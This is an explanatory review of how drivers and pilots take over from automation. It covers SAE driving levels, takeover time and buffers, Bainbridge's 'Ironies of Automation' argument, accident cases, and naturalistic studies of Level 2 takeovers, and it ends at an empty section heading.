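# Taking over from automation under time pressure: skill, workload and the evidence from driving and flying

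## How automation hands control back to a person

A takeover happens when a person resumes direct control of a vehicle, aircraft or process that automation was controlling. For example, a driver takes over when a self-steering car comes to roadworks it cannot handle, and a pilot takes over when the autopilot disconnects. Sometimes the person has plenty of time, but sometimes they have only a few seconds, after an hour in which they may or may not have been watching the automation. Designers often automate the parts of a task that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the person. Psychologists and engineers have long studied whether people can do the tasks left to them, particularly in driving and flying.

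In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote mostly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She found that automation leaves the operator with two jobs. The first is to check that the automation is working correctly. The second is to take over when it is not, or to call somebody more experienced who can. She argued that this second job requires more skill and a lighter workload than average. The second job depends on the first, because an operator who misses a fault will not take over in time. Cars and aircraft divide these jobs between person and machine in different ways.

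### Driving Levels 2, 3 and 4

The usual terms for automation in cars come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation that can drive wherever a typical driver could). Takeovers mainly concern Levels 2 and 3, and from Level 4 the car no longer needs a person to take over.

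| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who must act when the system reaches a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Automation | Driver | Driver, immediately, perhaps with no signal |
| 3 | Automation | Automation | Driver, normally after a signal |
| 4 | Automation | Automation | Automation |

A limit here is the edge of the conditions engineers designed the system for, which may include the type of road, speed, weather, time of day or state of the lane markings.

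At Level 2 the automation detects only some of the objects and events that matter, so the driver has to watch for the rest. Mercedes' MB.Drive Assist Pro, a current example, can drive through a city from the start of a trip to the destination, but the driver must pay attention and take over when necessary, according to DeMattia in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. United Nations rules on driver control assistance leave responsibility with the driver because these systems do only part of the driving.

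Level 3 automation lets the driver look away from the road and take up a non-driving task, which is anything a driver does while the car drives, such as reading or using a phone. The driver must still respond to a takeover request, a signal from the automation to resume control. SAE International compares this with hearing a telephone ring, which a person can notice without watching the telephone. A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request.

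A Level 4 car does not need a person to take over within its operating limits. If the motorway ends and the driver is asleep, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre (an automatic action, such as stopping, that lowers the risk when nobody takes over). Some Level 3 cars can do this too, for instance when there is a clear hard shoulder beside them, but the definition of Level 3, unlike that of Level 4, does not guarantee it in every case.

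An automation level describes the feature in use at the moment, so the same car may run at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 2 once the jam clears. The level also reflects the driver's intended role, whatever the driver actually does, so a Level 2 car remains at Level 2 even if the driver is reading messages.

Carmakers disagree about whether Level 3 is worth selling. BMW has left it off the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, though development continues (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Mercedes is also leaving Level 3 for now (Autohaus, *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*). But Volkswagen has begun tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road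 on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

### What the automation does in a cockpit

Airliners have no such levels. They have several separate devices, and Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, describe what each contributes:

- The autopilot moves the flight controls.
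- The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust, usually to hold a speed.
- The flight director works out which control inputs will put the aircraft on the desired path and displays them. It does not move the controls.
- The flight management computer holds the route, which the pilots enter in advance as a series of waypoints, courses, altitudes and speeds. It calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg when the aircraft reaches a waypoint.

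The Boeing 747-400 that they used also has an alerting system, which monitors for failures and recommends a remedy for many of them.

Pilots can switch off the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle separately, so a takeover in a cockpit may be partial. In one condition of the experiment by Casner and colleagues, pilots moved the control yoke by hand but followed the flight director's commands and left thrust to the autothrottle. In another, they had neither autopilot nor flight director, and set the thrust themselves while reading the primary instruments. People in aviation may call both manual flying, though the second gives the pilot much more to do.

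### One takeover on a timeline

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling along a motorway at 100 km/h while the driver reads something on the dashboard screen. A crashed vehicle blocks the lane about 280 metres ahead, which is ten seconds away at that speed. The times below are invented to show how the parts of a handover fit together.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car gives a takeover request |
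| 1 s | The driver's eyes reach the road |
| 2 s | Hands are on the wheel and a foot is over the pedals |
| 1 to 4 s | The driver works out what is ahead, what is alongside and what to do |
| 4 s | First deliberate input: the driver steers towards the next lane |
| 9 s | The car is steady in the new lane |
| 10 s | The car would have reached the crashed vehicle if nobody had acted |

The time budget is the time from the takeover request, or from the appearance of the hazard if there is no request, until the automation reaches its limit or a collision occurs. Here it is ten seconds. Takeover time starts at the same moment and stops at the person's first deliberate control input, so here it is four seconds. What is left over is the takeover buffer:

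takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time = 10 s − 4 s = 6 s

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, proposed the buffer to relate the other two quantities. The buffer can be negative. A driver who needed eleven seconds in this example would have a buffer of minus one second, and would be too late unless the car braked by itself.

Researchers differ on when takeover time ends. Some stop the clock when the driver takes hold of the controls, at two seconds in the example. Liang and colleagues prefer the first conscious input, because putting the hands back on the wheel may be little more than a reflex, which a driver can do quickly without yet knowing what is wrong. They note that experimenters commonly identify conscious input by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent of the way.

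Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, list other intervals that researchers measure, including the time until the gaze responds, until the eyes are on the road and until the hands are on the wheel. These stages overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while studying the traffic and may begin steering before understanding much of it. Across the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, takeover time averaged a little under three seconds but varied very widely.

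Takeover time ends at the person's first input. Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the person controls the vehicle from then on. Researchers often judge the danger by time to collision, the gap to an object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For the stationary wreck 280 metres away, it is ten seconds. For a lorry the same distance ahead and moving at 60 km/h, it is about 25 seconds, because the car gains on the lorry at only 40 km/h.

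*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets time limits for this sequence. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane without further input from the driver, at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The system must keep operating during the takeover request and step up the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request, unless a severe failure occurs, in which case it may begin at once. Any film or game on the car's own display must stop as soon as the request begins.

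### Four ways control comes back

The example above involved an urgent request to take over. Control can also return at a prearranged time, without any signal, or because the person overrides the automation.

In a planned handover, the need to take over is known in advance. For example, a car may be due to leave the motorway at a certain exit when its automation works only on motorways. Under the United Nations regulation, the takeover request must come early enough that the car can still stop before the exit if the driver ignores it. Pilots also make planned handovers when they disconnect the autopilot at a chosen point on the approach and land by hand.

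An urgent request follows an unplanned event, such as a load falling from a lorry, lane markings disappearing or a radar sensor failing. The system can make the request only after it detects the problem, so the time budget depends on how far ahead it can detect problems of that kind.

A silent failure is a failure or error of the automation that comes with no warning. For example, a Level 2 system may not recognise an object in the lane, and so cannot warn the driver about it. The time budget starts when the hazard appears, so some of it has passed before the driver notices. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so that the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control.

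When a tyre bursts at Level 3, the automation has not failed and may not issue a request to take over. SAE International still expects the driver to feel the car pulling to one side and to act.

The last way is for a person to override automation that is acting wrongly. For example, adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to keep a gap to the car in front, may let the gap shrink in a curve, so the driver brakes. Many such overrides begin with a silent failure, so the two categories overlap. An override differs in that the automation is still operating the controls, and the person has to overrule it as well as steer or brake. Designers have to make overriding easy to do on purpose but hard to do by accident. Under the United Nations regulation, a driver's steering input overrides the system only above a certain force and duration, and braking overrides it when the driver brakes harder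 than the system. During an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a crash, the system may delay switching itself off until the danger has passed.

Most of these are forced takeovers, which the person must make because the automation cannot continue safely or is acting wrongly. In a discretionary takeover, the person chooses to take control although the automation could have continued. A driver may do this because they enjoy driving a particular stretch of road or dislike the lane that the car has picked. Casner and colleagues note that many airlines also let pilots turn the automation off now and then to practise.

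A takeover can be forced without being hurried, as when a driver must take over at the end of a Level 3 motorway section but gets two minutes' notice. Zhang and colleagues included only studies in which drivers responded to a takeover request or a critical event on the road, so their averages describe forced takeovers and exclude voluntary ones.

### Skill and workload

Taking over draws on both hand-eye and cognitive skill. Hand-eye skill is scanning the instruments or the road and moving the controls by the right amount at the right time, as a pilot does when holding an altitude by hand. Cognitive skill is tracking the state of the system, recognising and diagnosing faults, and deciding what to do next. A pilot uses it, for example, when noticing that the altimeter disagrees with the one across the cockpit and realising that it is wrong. Bainbridge made much the same distinction for plant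 operators, who need manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to find out what went wrong.

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person relative to that person's capacity at the time. A radio call that a pilot barely notices in cruise can overload the same pilot during an abandoned landing, and a tired driver may struggle with a merge that is easy when rested.

### Why a car and an airliner differ

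Research on takeovers borrows freely between driving and flying, but pilots and drivers are prepared very differently. Airline pilots are professionals with recent practice. The sixteen 747 pilots who volunteered for the study by Casner and colleagues had an average of 17,844 flight hours, 623 of them in the previous year. American rules also bar pilots from flying on instruments if they have gone more than six months without practice. Most drivers pass one test, often when young, and nobody checks afterwards whether they can still handle an emergency.

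A pilot also has a copilot, who on a real flight points out odd readings and suggests solutions. This help is substantial enough that Casner and colleagues told their stand-in copilot to withhold it, so that they could measure what each pilot managed alone. A driver may have a passenger, but the passenger has probably not been watching the road and cannot brake.

Height also gives a pilot time. An airliner at 35,000 feet that started to sink at 5,000 feet a minute would take seven minutes to reach sea level, whereas the car in the earlier example had ten seconds. This advantage shrinks near the ground. At 500 feet on an approach, descending at 700 feet a minute, an aircraft is about 43 seconds from touching down.

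Drivers have one advantage over pilots, which is that they can often end an emergency by stopping, although stopping on a motorway is not always safe. Bainbridge gave an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that cannot be shut down, so somebody or something has to stabilise it.

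## Bainbridge's argument that a takeover needs more skill and less load

Before she wrote about takeovers, Bainbridge studied factory work, where most events are slow. Her doctoral research was on operators who divided electricity among five steel-melting furnaces. The steelworks had a limit on the power it could use in each half-hour and paid heavy penalties for exceeding it, so the operator had to decide when to cut the supply to a furnace, and which furnace to cut. The job averaged nine or ten control actions an hour, as Bainbridge reported in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (1974), so physical speed did not limit the operators.

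To learn how operators made decisions, she asked experienced operators and university students to think aloud while they ran a computer simulation of the furnaces. The students waited for power use to go wrong and then corrected it. The experienced operators tended to keep track of which furnace would change next and how they would respond, so they had often chosen an action before they had to take it. However, the two groups' control actions differed little, and the benefit of experience showed mainly in what people said they were thinking.

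Her other starting point was the cockpit. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a review for NASA, Wiener and Curry (1980) asked, but did not answer, whether a pilot who switches from watching to controlling suffers a "warmup" delay, and how quickly manual skills fade without use. People who trained pilots had told them that those who used automation heavily lost a noticeable amount of skill. One training manager had doubled the en-route training of copilots moving from the highly automated L-1011 to the older 707, after finding them inactive or complacent. But Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which anyone had named lost flying skill as a contributing factor. Three years later Bainbridge cited their review on other points, and assumed that skills fade and that a person needs time to catch up.

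### The argument in five premises

The core of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* is a single sentence at the end of a paragraph about manual skill. Joined to what she wrote on either side of it, it comes to this:

1. When a person has to take over, something has probably gone wrong.
2. When something has gone wrong, controlling the process takes unusual actions.
3. Unusual actions take more skill than average.
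4. They also take spare mental capacity, so the person's workload should be lower than average.
5. Working under automation lets skill fade and leaves the person without a current picture of the process, and catching up adds to the workload.

It follows that people are least prepared for a takeover when they most need to be prepared.

Bainbridge introduced premises 3 and 4 with "one can argue" and cited no experiment for them. Premise 1 is a claim about how often takeovers follow a fault, so only records of real takeovers can settle it.

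The first four premises describe what a takeover demands, and the fifth describes the state of the person who has to take over. Either would be a problem on its own. A driver who had lost basic driving skills would be in trouble even if takeovers required nothing more, and a well-practised pilot could still meet a fault that was too hard to handle.

Bainbridge (1998), in *Processes underlying human performance*, explained more fully why an unusual situation takes up mental capacity. With practice, people learn to do a stable task almost without thinking, which leaves them free to attend to other things. After a fault, the practised method may no longer fit, so they have to work out a new one. Most experienced drivers can hold a conversation on an easy road but stop talking when the driving gets difficult.

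Skill also affects workload, so premises 3 and 4 are not independent. Bainbridge described a 1972 study by Sperandio of air traffic controllers, who spent 18 per cent of their time on the radio when they had one aircraft. At that rate nine aircraft would have taken 162 per cent of their time, but the controllers spent only 87 per cent. They had shortened their messages and sent every aircraft through a standard holding point instead of treating each one individually. Expert controllers switched to the standard method at lower workloads than others did. Someone who has lost skill probably has fewer such methods and so faces a higher workload in the same emergency.

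Bainbridge's chapter includes an inverted-U curve, in which people perform worst when their arousal is very low or very high. An operator who has sat for hours with nothing to do may respond badly despite having plenty of spare capacity, so premise 4 cannot mean that less load is always better.

### How a takeover can make things worse

Suppose an operator has to raise the temperature of a tank from 60 to 70 degrees by opening a steam valve. An experienced operator opens it by about the right amount and leaves it alone, and the temperature climbs smoothly to 70. A beginner opens it too far, sees no change at first because the tank heats slowly, and opens it further. When the temperature passes 70, the beginner closes the valve too much, and the temperature falls back below 70.

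Experienced process operators, unlike inexperienced ones, know how large an input to make and when, so they can act without waiting to see the result. Bainbridge cited several studies that found this difference. She argued that disuse damages these fine judgements in particular, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching automation may control the process like a beginner.

The oscillation makes the fault harder to find. If the tank reaches 76 degrees, the operator cannot easily tell whether the valve has stuck or they opened it too far. Each swing also requires another correction, which adds to the workload just when the operator needs time to think.

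The studies compared beginners with experienced operators, but Bainbridge inferred from them that an experienced operator who is out of practice resembles a beginner. She gave no source for the claim that skill fades without practice. Unlike a beginner, a person who once had a skill may recover it after a few attempts. Only experiments on people who have stopped practising can show how much skill they lose.

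Barry Strauch (2018), who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared Bainbridge's argument with later accidents in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. In one, the captain and staff captain of a cruise ship entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they raised the steering limit, which silenced the alarms but allowed sharper turns, and then left the bridge. The second mate saw the ship turning too sharply, switched to manual steering and set off growing swings. The ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

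The swings and the mate's confusion about their cause closely fit Bainbridge's description. It is less clear that the mate had lost a skill. Investigators blamed the settings, the two senior officers' failure to steady the ship before leaving, and poor training in the navigation system, so the mate may never have had the skill. The captain and staff captain ran back and steadied the ship without understanding what was wrong either, so regaining control evidently did not depend on a correct diagnosis.

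Bainbridge thought that automation also weakens cognitive skill. People find it harder to recall how a process behaves if they rarely use the knowledge, much as they forget a school subject after the exam. Operators of an automated process also lack a current picture of it, meaning the predictions and plans they would build up while controlling it themselves, which are more useful than the raw readings. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over from automation in a hurry has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

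Bainbridge later described something similar in air traffic control, where controllers build their picture of the airspace from scratch at the start of a shift and then only have to fit each new aircraft into it. The 15 to 30 minutes that process operators took was a habit, though, and nobody had measured how much of that time they needed. A driver needs less time to understand three lanes of motorway than an operator needs to understand a chemical plant, but may have only seconds.

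### Average compared with what?

The meaning of "average" in premises 3 and 4 is unclear. If it is an average over operating time, Bainbridge is claiming that a takeover demands more of the operator than a typical minute on the job does. That is almost certainly true, but it does not prove much, because a typical minute of supervising a Level 2 car on an empty motorway demands very little. A takeover could demand far more and still be well within the driver's ability.

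The claim is much stronger if "average" means the average operator, because the person who takes over should then be better than most people who do the job. A plant can sometimes arrange this by calling in somebody more experienced, but a carmaker cannot, because roughly half of its customers will be worse drivers than average.

Third, the average could be taken over tasks, which would compare a takeover with the other things an operator does by hand. Some plants automate normal running but leave start-up to people. If start-up is as hard as dealing with a typical fault, premise 3 could be false for an operator who often starts the plant.

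Bainbridge seems to mix these meanings. She appears to be asking for an operator who is more skilled than other operators but less loaded than that same operator is at other times.

An experimenter can test these premises without using the word. To test premise 5, they can give the same emergency to people who have been relying on automation and to similar people who have been in manual control throughout. To test premises 3 and 4, they can compare how well people handle the emergency with how well they handle routine control, at different levels of skill and workload.

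### When the right action is simple

Premise 2 looks doubtful for driving. If a Level 2 car fails to detect a stationary lorry, the driver should brake, which drivers do many times on an ordinary trip, and the sensor fault does not change how the brake pedal works. Pilots also rehearse their responses to many emergencies, such as shutting down a failed engine or abandoning a take-off. If people regularly perform or rehearse the right response to a failure, it is hard to see why that response should take more than average skill.

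Bainbridge's later chapter suggests the reply that the action comes at the end of a longer process. Bainbridge imagined a pilot who sees a warning light for low engine oil. Even if shutting down the engine is routine, deciding whether to do it may not be, because the pilot has to judge whether the engine or the instrument is at fault and predict what will happen next. They also have to weigh arriving on time against safety, and check the other engines and the available runways.

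The crew of a Boeing 747SP had trouble with this earlier stage and did not recognise in time that they had to take over. The aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet on its way to San Francisco when one of its four engines lost power. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger control inputs until it reached its limit and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a spiral dive. As Strauch recounts, investigators thought the captain would probably have avoided the accident by disconnecting the autopilot and flying by hand as soon as the engine lost power, as all pilots learn to do.

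Wiener and Curry describe two other accidents in which the action was familiar but the choice was hard. Soon after a small airliner took off from Los Angeles, a device that detects engine failure wrongly shut down the right propeller. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was working, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific. In Denver, a false stall warning went off just as a DC-9 was about to leave the ground. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before, but they had a split second to decide whether this one was real. They braked and ran off the end of the runway.

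These accidents show that people can fail to choose a simple action correctly, but not how often this happens, since takeovers that go well rarely lead to an investigation. In *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, Baxter and colleagues (2012) concluded that Bainbridge's ironies persist, but they also could not say precisely how widespread the problems were, because they relied on published and reported cases.

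The reply saves premise 2 in many cases, but if the unusual part is recognising the problem and choosing what to do, then cognitive skill matters most and the oscillating tank is largely irrelevant. In some emergencies, recognising the problem is easy too. A driver who is watching the road and sees brake lights ahead knows immediately what to do. The driver may have to brake unusually hard, but otherwise premise 2 is false in this case, and the takeover requires ordinary skill applied quickly.

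### Noticing that something is wrong

The 747SP crew were in difficulty before they tried to take over, because they had not noticed how much the autopilot was compensating. Bainbridge's separate claim that people are poor monitors applies here. She based it on laboratory studies of vigilance, in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring.

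The claim about monitoring and the argument about takeovers are separate, and either could be true without the other, though people often treat them as one. Wiener and Curry mention a Pan American 707 whose autopilot disconnected unobtrusively at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic. The aircraft lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it. They monitored badly but took over successfully. On the cruise ship, the second mate noticed the sharp turns but took over badly. A perfect alarm would have helped the 707's crew but not the mate, who already knew that something was wrong.

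The two problems affect each other, since noticing a fault late uses up part of the time budget. Knowledge of the process also helps with both, because someone monitoring it has to know how it normally behaves to spot a departure. Bainbridge therefore doubted that a plant could leave monitoring to unskilled staff.

### How much time the failure leaves

Bainbridge's recommendations depended on how quickly the failure develops and on whether the process can simply stop. She did not think more skill and less load would make every takeover possible.

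| Situation | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The operator has several minutes to work out what is happening | The operator can shut the process down by hand |
| The failure is faster, but still leaves time for a practised response | The operator uses overlearned responses to buy time, and automation performs any actions that the operator has no time for |
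| The failure takes only a few seconds and gives no earlier warning | Automation must respond reliably, whatever that costs |

In the last case, she thought nobody should build the process if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

An overlearned response is one practised until it takes almost no thought. By recommending such responses, Bainbridge accepted that an emergency action need not be unusual for the person performing it. If engineers can foresee a failure, operators can rehearse the response on a simulator until it is familiar. Premise 2 then applies mainly to failures that nobody foresaw or that operators have not rehearsed. In her later chapter, Bainbridge pointed out that overlearning works well while conditions stay the same but can lead people into errors when conditions change.

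Driving doesn't fit this scheme neatly. If a Level 2 car misses an obstacle two seconds away, the case falls in the last row of the table, and by Bainbridge's standard the car has to brake by itself. More skill or a lighter workload would help the driver very little, because there is hardly time to act. A Level 3 takeover request that gives the driver ten seconds seems to fit the row above, except that this row assumes frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and most drivers have never rehearsed a takeover. Bainbridge also gave no figure for how much longer than "a few seconds" a practised response needs.

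## Whether a takeover usually means that something is wrong

Bainbridge's first premise is that something has probably gone wrong when a person has to take over. But drivers also take over to leave a motorway, stop at a red light or go faster. Researchers have now recorded thousands of takeovers on ordinary roads, so it is possible to check how many followed a problem.

The premise that a takeover usually means something is wrong can be read in two ways. The strong reading is that more than half of takeovers happen in abnormal conditions. The weak reading is only that abnormal conditions are more common during takeovers than at other times. The weak reading is much easier to satisfy, as an example with invented numbers shows.

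### How takeovers select for trouble

Suppose conditions are abnormal in 0.1 per cent of the minutes that a fleet of cars drives itself. Drivers take over in 50 per cent of the abnormal minutes and in 0.05 per cent of the normal ones. About half of all takeovers then happen in abnormal conditions, which is 500 times the base rate of 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose the cars work only on motorways, so drivers also have to take over at every exit. These planned handovers raise the takeover rate in normal minutes to 5 per cent. Only about 1 per cent of takeovers now happen in abnormal minutes, though this is still ten times the base rate.

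| Invented example | In 1,000 abnormal minutes | In 999,000 normal minutes | Share of takeovers that are abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers without planned handovers | 500 | about 500 | about 50% |
| Takeovers with planned handovers | 500 | 49,950 | about 1% |

The general rule is:

odds that a takeover is abnormal = odds that any minute is abnormal × (takeover rate in abnormal minutes ÷ takeover rate in normal minutes)

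Here one minute in 1,000 is abnormal, so most takeovers are abnormal only if drivers are more than 999 times as likely to take over in an abnormal minute as in a normal one. Without planned handovers they are 1,000 times as likely, which is just enough. With planned handovers they are only ten times as likely, so most takeovers happen in normal minutes.

Both cases have 500 abnormal takeovers, so adding the motorway exits made the average takeover easier without removing any of the hard ones. Both also have 500 abnormal minutes in which nobody took over, and a researcher who studies only takeovers will miss these.

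Airline flying is probably like the case with planned handovers, because pilots routinely disconnect the autopilot to land by hand. If the autopilot disconnected unexpectedly on one flight in 1,000 (another invented figure) and pilots landed every flight by hand, only about one disconnection in 1,000 would be unexpected.

### What drivers are doing when they take over

Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 models of Level 2 car for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. Their dataset, ADAS-TO (for "advanced driver-assistance systems" and "takeover"), comes from recordings by openpilot, an open-source program that can either drive the car or only record while the manufacturer's system drives. Each clip covers the ten seconds before the system switched off and the ten seconds after. The manufacturer's system was driving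 in about two-thirds of the clips.

Wang and Zhou sorted the clips by what the car was doing:

| Situation | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane or following another vehicle | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a red light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes or merging | 2,581 | 16% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

About 60 per cent of the takeovers came with a turn, a lane change or a stop at a junction, which are normal parts of a trip. This figure is approximate, because when members of the research team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, their labels matched the originals 79 per cent of the time. The labels also record the manoeuvre but not the driver's motive, so some of the lane changes may have been made to avoid a hazard. And people who install openpilot are probably keener on automation than most drivers.

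Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, reached a similar result by grouping takeovers according to how the car moved in the next ten seconds. They studied 214 takeovers by eight drivers using Cadillac's Super Cruise and 525 by eight drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, both Level 2 systems. In 67 per cent of the Super Cruise takeovers and 62 per cent of the Autopilot ones, the car carried on at about 63 mph with little braking or steering. Seven Super Cruise takeovers and 25 Autopilot ones fell into a group they called evasive manoeuvres, and these mostly happened in slow traffic, at average speeds below 20 mph. Even hard braking often had an ordinary explanation, since half of the Autopilot takeovers followed by it came within a minute of the car leaving the highway.

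A car's movements are only indirect evidence of why the driver took over, so Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked drivers for their reasons in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*. Seventeen Porsche employees commuted for a week in cars with a Level 1 system, which controlled speed while they steered, and recorded a spoken explanation after each intervention. They intervened 3,335 times in 93 hours, or once every 1.7 minutes on average.

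| Reason for intervening | Share, with each driver weighted equally |
|---|---|
| The driver preferred something else, such as a higher speed | 53.7% |
| The traffic situation was beyond what the system was built for | 27.7% |
| The system had wrong information | 12.3% |
| Accidental, unknown or other | about 6% |

System errors caused only 12.3 per cent of the interventions. These errors included failing to detect the car in front, reacting to a car parked at the roadside and misreading a speed limit. They still led to an intervention about once every 14 minutes, which is frequent.

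The study probably overstates the share of takeovers made out of preference, because it counted some interventions in which the driver never took control. The most common preference was for a different speed on a straight road, and in nearly three-quarters of those cases the driver changed the set speed with a lever. Without these cases, the share attributed to preference falls from 54 to about 35 per cent of the original total. The system was also less capable than a current Level 2 car, and Schwager and colleagues chose mostly rural routes where it would have many situations to handle.

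Surveys and interviews also show that drivers take over for a mixture of reasons. In *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, 76 per cent of respondents said they switch the automation off when they do not trust it, and 68 per cent said they do so when driving is fun. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed Tesla users and sorted their reasons into 35 types. Only seven of the types concerned situations that the automation could not handle, while 17 concerned how the driver saw the automation. These are counts of types, though, and one type may account for far more takeovers than another.

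### Takeovers in the middle of ordinary driving

To study takeovers that were not part of a planned manoeuvre, Wang and Zhou excluded turns, lane changes, junction stops and unclear cases. This left 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle.

Most of these takeovers involved braking or steering, and in 65.6 per cent of those, the driver began to act before the system switched off. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, because pressing the brake is a common way to switch the system off. This order suggests that these drivers usually stepped in by choice or in response to the road, rather than because the system had already switched off. But it does not show what prompted them, and gaps this short depend partly on how each car records its signals.

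In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the driver took over than in the five seconds before.

This sounds worse than it is, because time to collision can keep falling while a driver brakes perfectly well. Suppose the gap is 40 metres and the car is closing at 10 metres per second, so that the time to collision is four seconds. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, then:

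change in time to collision per second = −1 + *s* × *b* ÷ *c*²

The time to collision starts to rise only when the braking rate *b* exceeds *c*² ÷ *s*, the square of the closing speed divided by the gap, which here is 2.5 metres per second squared. If a driver brakes steadily at 1.5, the time to collision falls from four seconds to about three before it recovers, and the gap stops shrinking with nearly seven metres left.

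Wang and Zhou's other figures suggest that most of these cases were mild. In takeovers where the car was approaching a vehicle ahead, the median lowest time to collision fell from 12.8 seconds before disengagement to 8.7 seconds after it. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Where the car was still closing at disengagement, Wang and Zhou estimated that half the cases were resolved within about 2.1 seconds and three-quarters within five. They counted a case as resolved when the car stopped closing or the time to collision returned to its earlier level. These figures don't show what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

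Wang and Zhou also compared approaches that ended in a takeover with approaches that did not, which is a more direct test of the weak reading. They fitted a model of braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to simulate how a person would have driven during each second before the takeover, starting from the same position and speed. They compared looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap. Of 1,887 approaches, 308 ended in disengagement within three seconds. Each extra 0.01 per second of looming, beyond what the model predicted, went with about 20 per cent higher odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second.

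Drivers therefore tend to take over when the car is approaching another vehicle faster than a person would. The weak reading of the premise holds here if approaching too fast counts as something wrong. However, adding the measure to simpler information such as speed and current looming only raised prediction accuracy from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### The safety-critical cases

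Wang and Zhou looked separately for takeovers that might have been dangerous. They screened 5,781 that began above 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), using nine indicators, any one of which was enough for selection. Five had fixed thresholds:

- a time to collision below 2 seconds
- braking harder than 5 metres per second squared
- total acceleration above half the force of gravity
- less than a second until the car crossed a lane line
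- a position more than 0.85 metres from the centre of the lane

The other four picked out roughly the most extreme 2 per cent of cases for sudden changes in acceleration, a rapid fall in time to collision, sudden rotation of the car and fast steering. The team then watched 749 cases and labelled what was happening, allowing several labels per case.

| Context | Cases | Share of the 749 |
|---|---|---|
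| Closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead | 323 | 43.1% |
| Sharp curve | 122 | 16.3% |
| Large or very close vehicle nearby | 107 | 14.3% |
| Another vehicle cutting in suddenly | 82 | 10.9% |
| Merging or splitting lanes, or changing lane lines | 69 | 9.2% |
| Lane lines hard to see | 58 | 7.7% |
| Oncoming traffic | 29 | 3.9% |
| Car swaying in its lane | 20 | 2.7% |
| Warning sign or similar danger | 16 | 2.1% |
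| Bump or disturbance in the road | 14 | 1.9% |
| Other | 30 | 4.0% |

Many of the 323 rapid-closing cases were serious, with the time to collision falling below two seconds after the takeover in 40 per cent of them. In 97 cases, the video showed a relevant vehicle ahead that was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or did not match it. These are the most likely silent failures in the dataset, though the recordings cannot show whether a sensor, the tracking software or something else was responsible.

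The 749 cases are about 13 per cent of the takeovers screened, but this is not an estimate of how often takeovers are dangerous. The indicators based on the top 2 per cent would have selected cases even if every driver had been safe. Several indicators also measure what the driver did, so a takeover could have been selected because the driver braked hard for no good reason. A cut-in can also be dangerous while the automation is working as designed, and an automation error, such as misreading a speed limit, may endanger nobody.

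Takeover requests in Level 2 cars also seem to be mostly harmless. In *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) lent cars to 120 people for four weeks each. The participants drove 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both steering and speed automated. None of the 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes recorded was associated with a takeover request. This is weak evidence about silent failures, though, because they come without a takeover request.

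### What disengagement reports leave out

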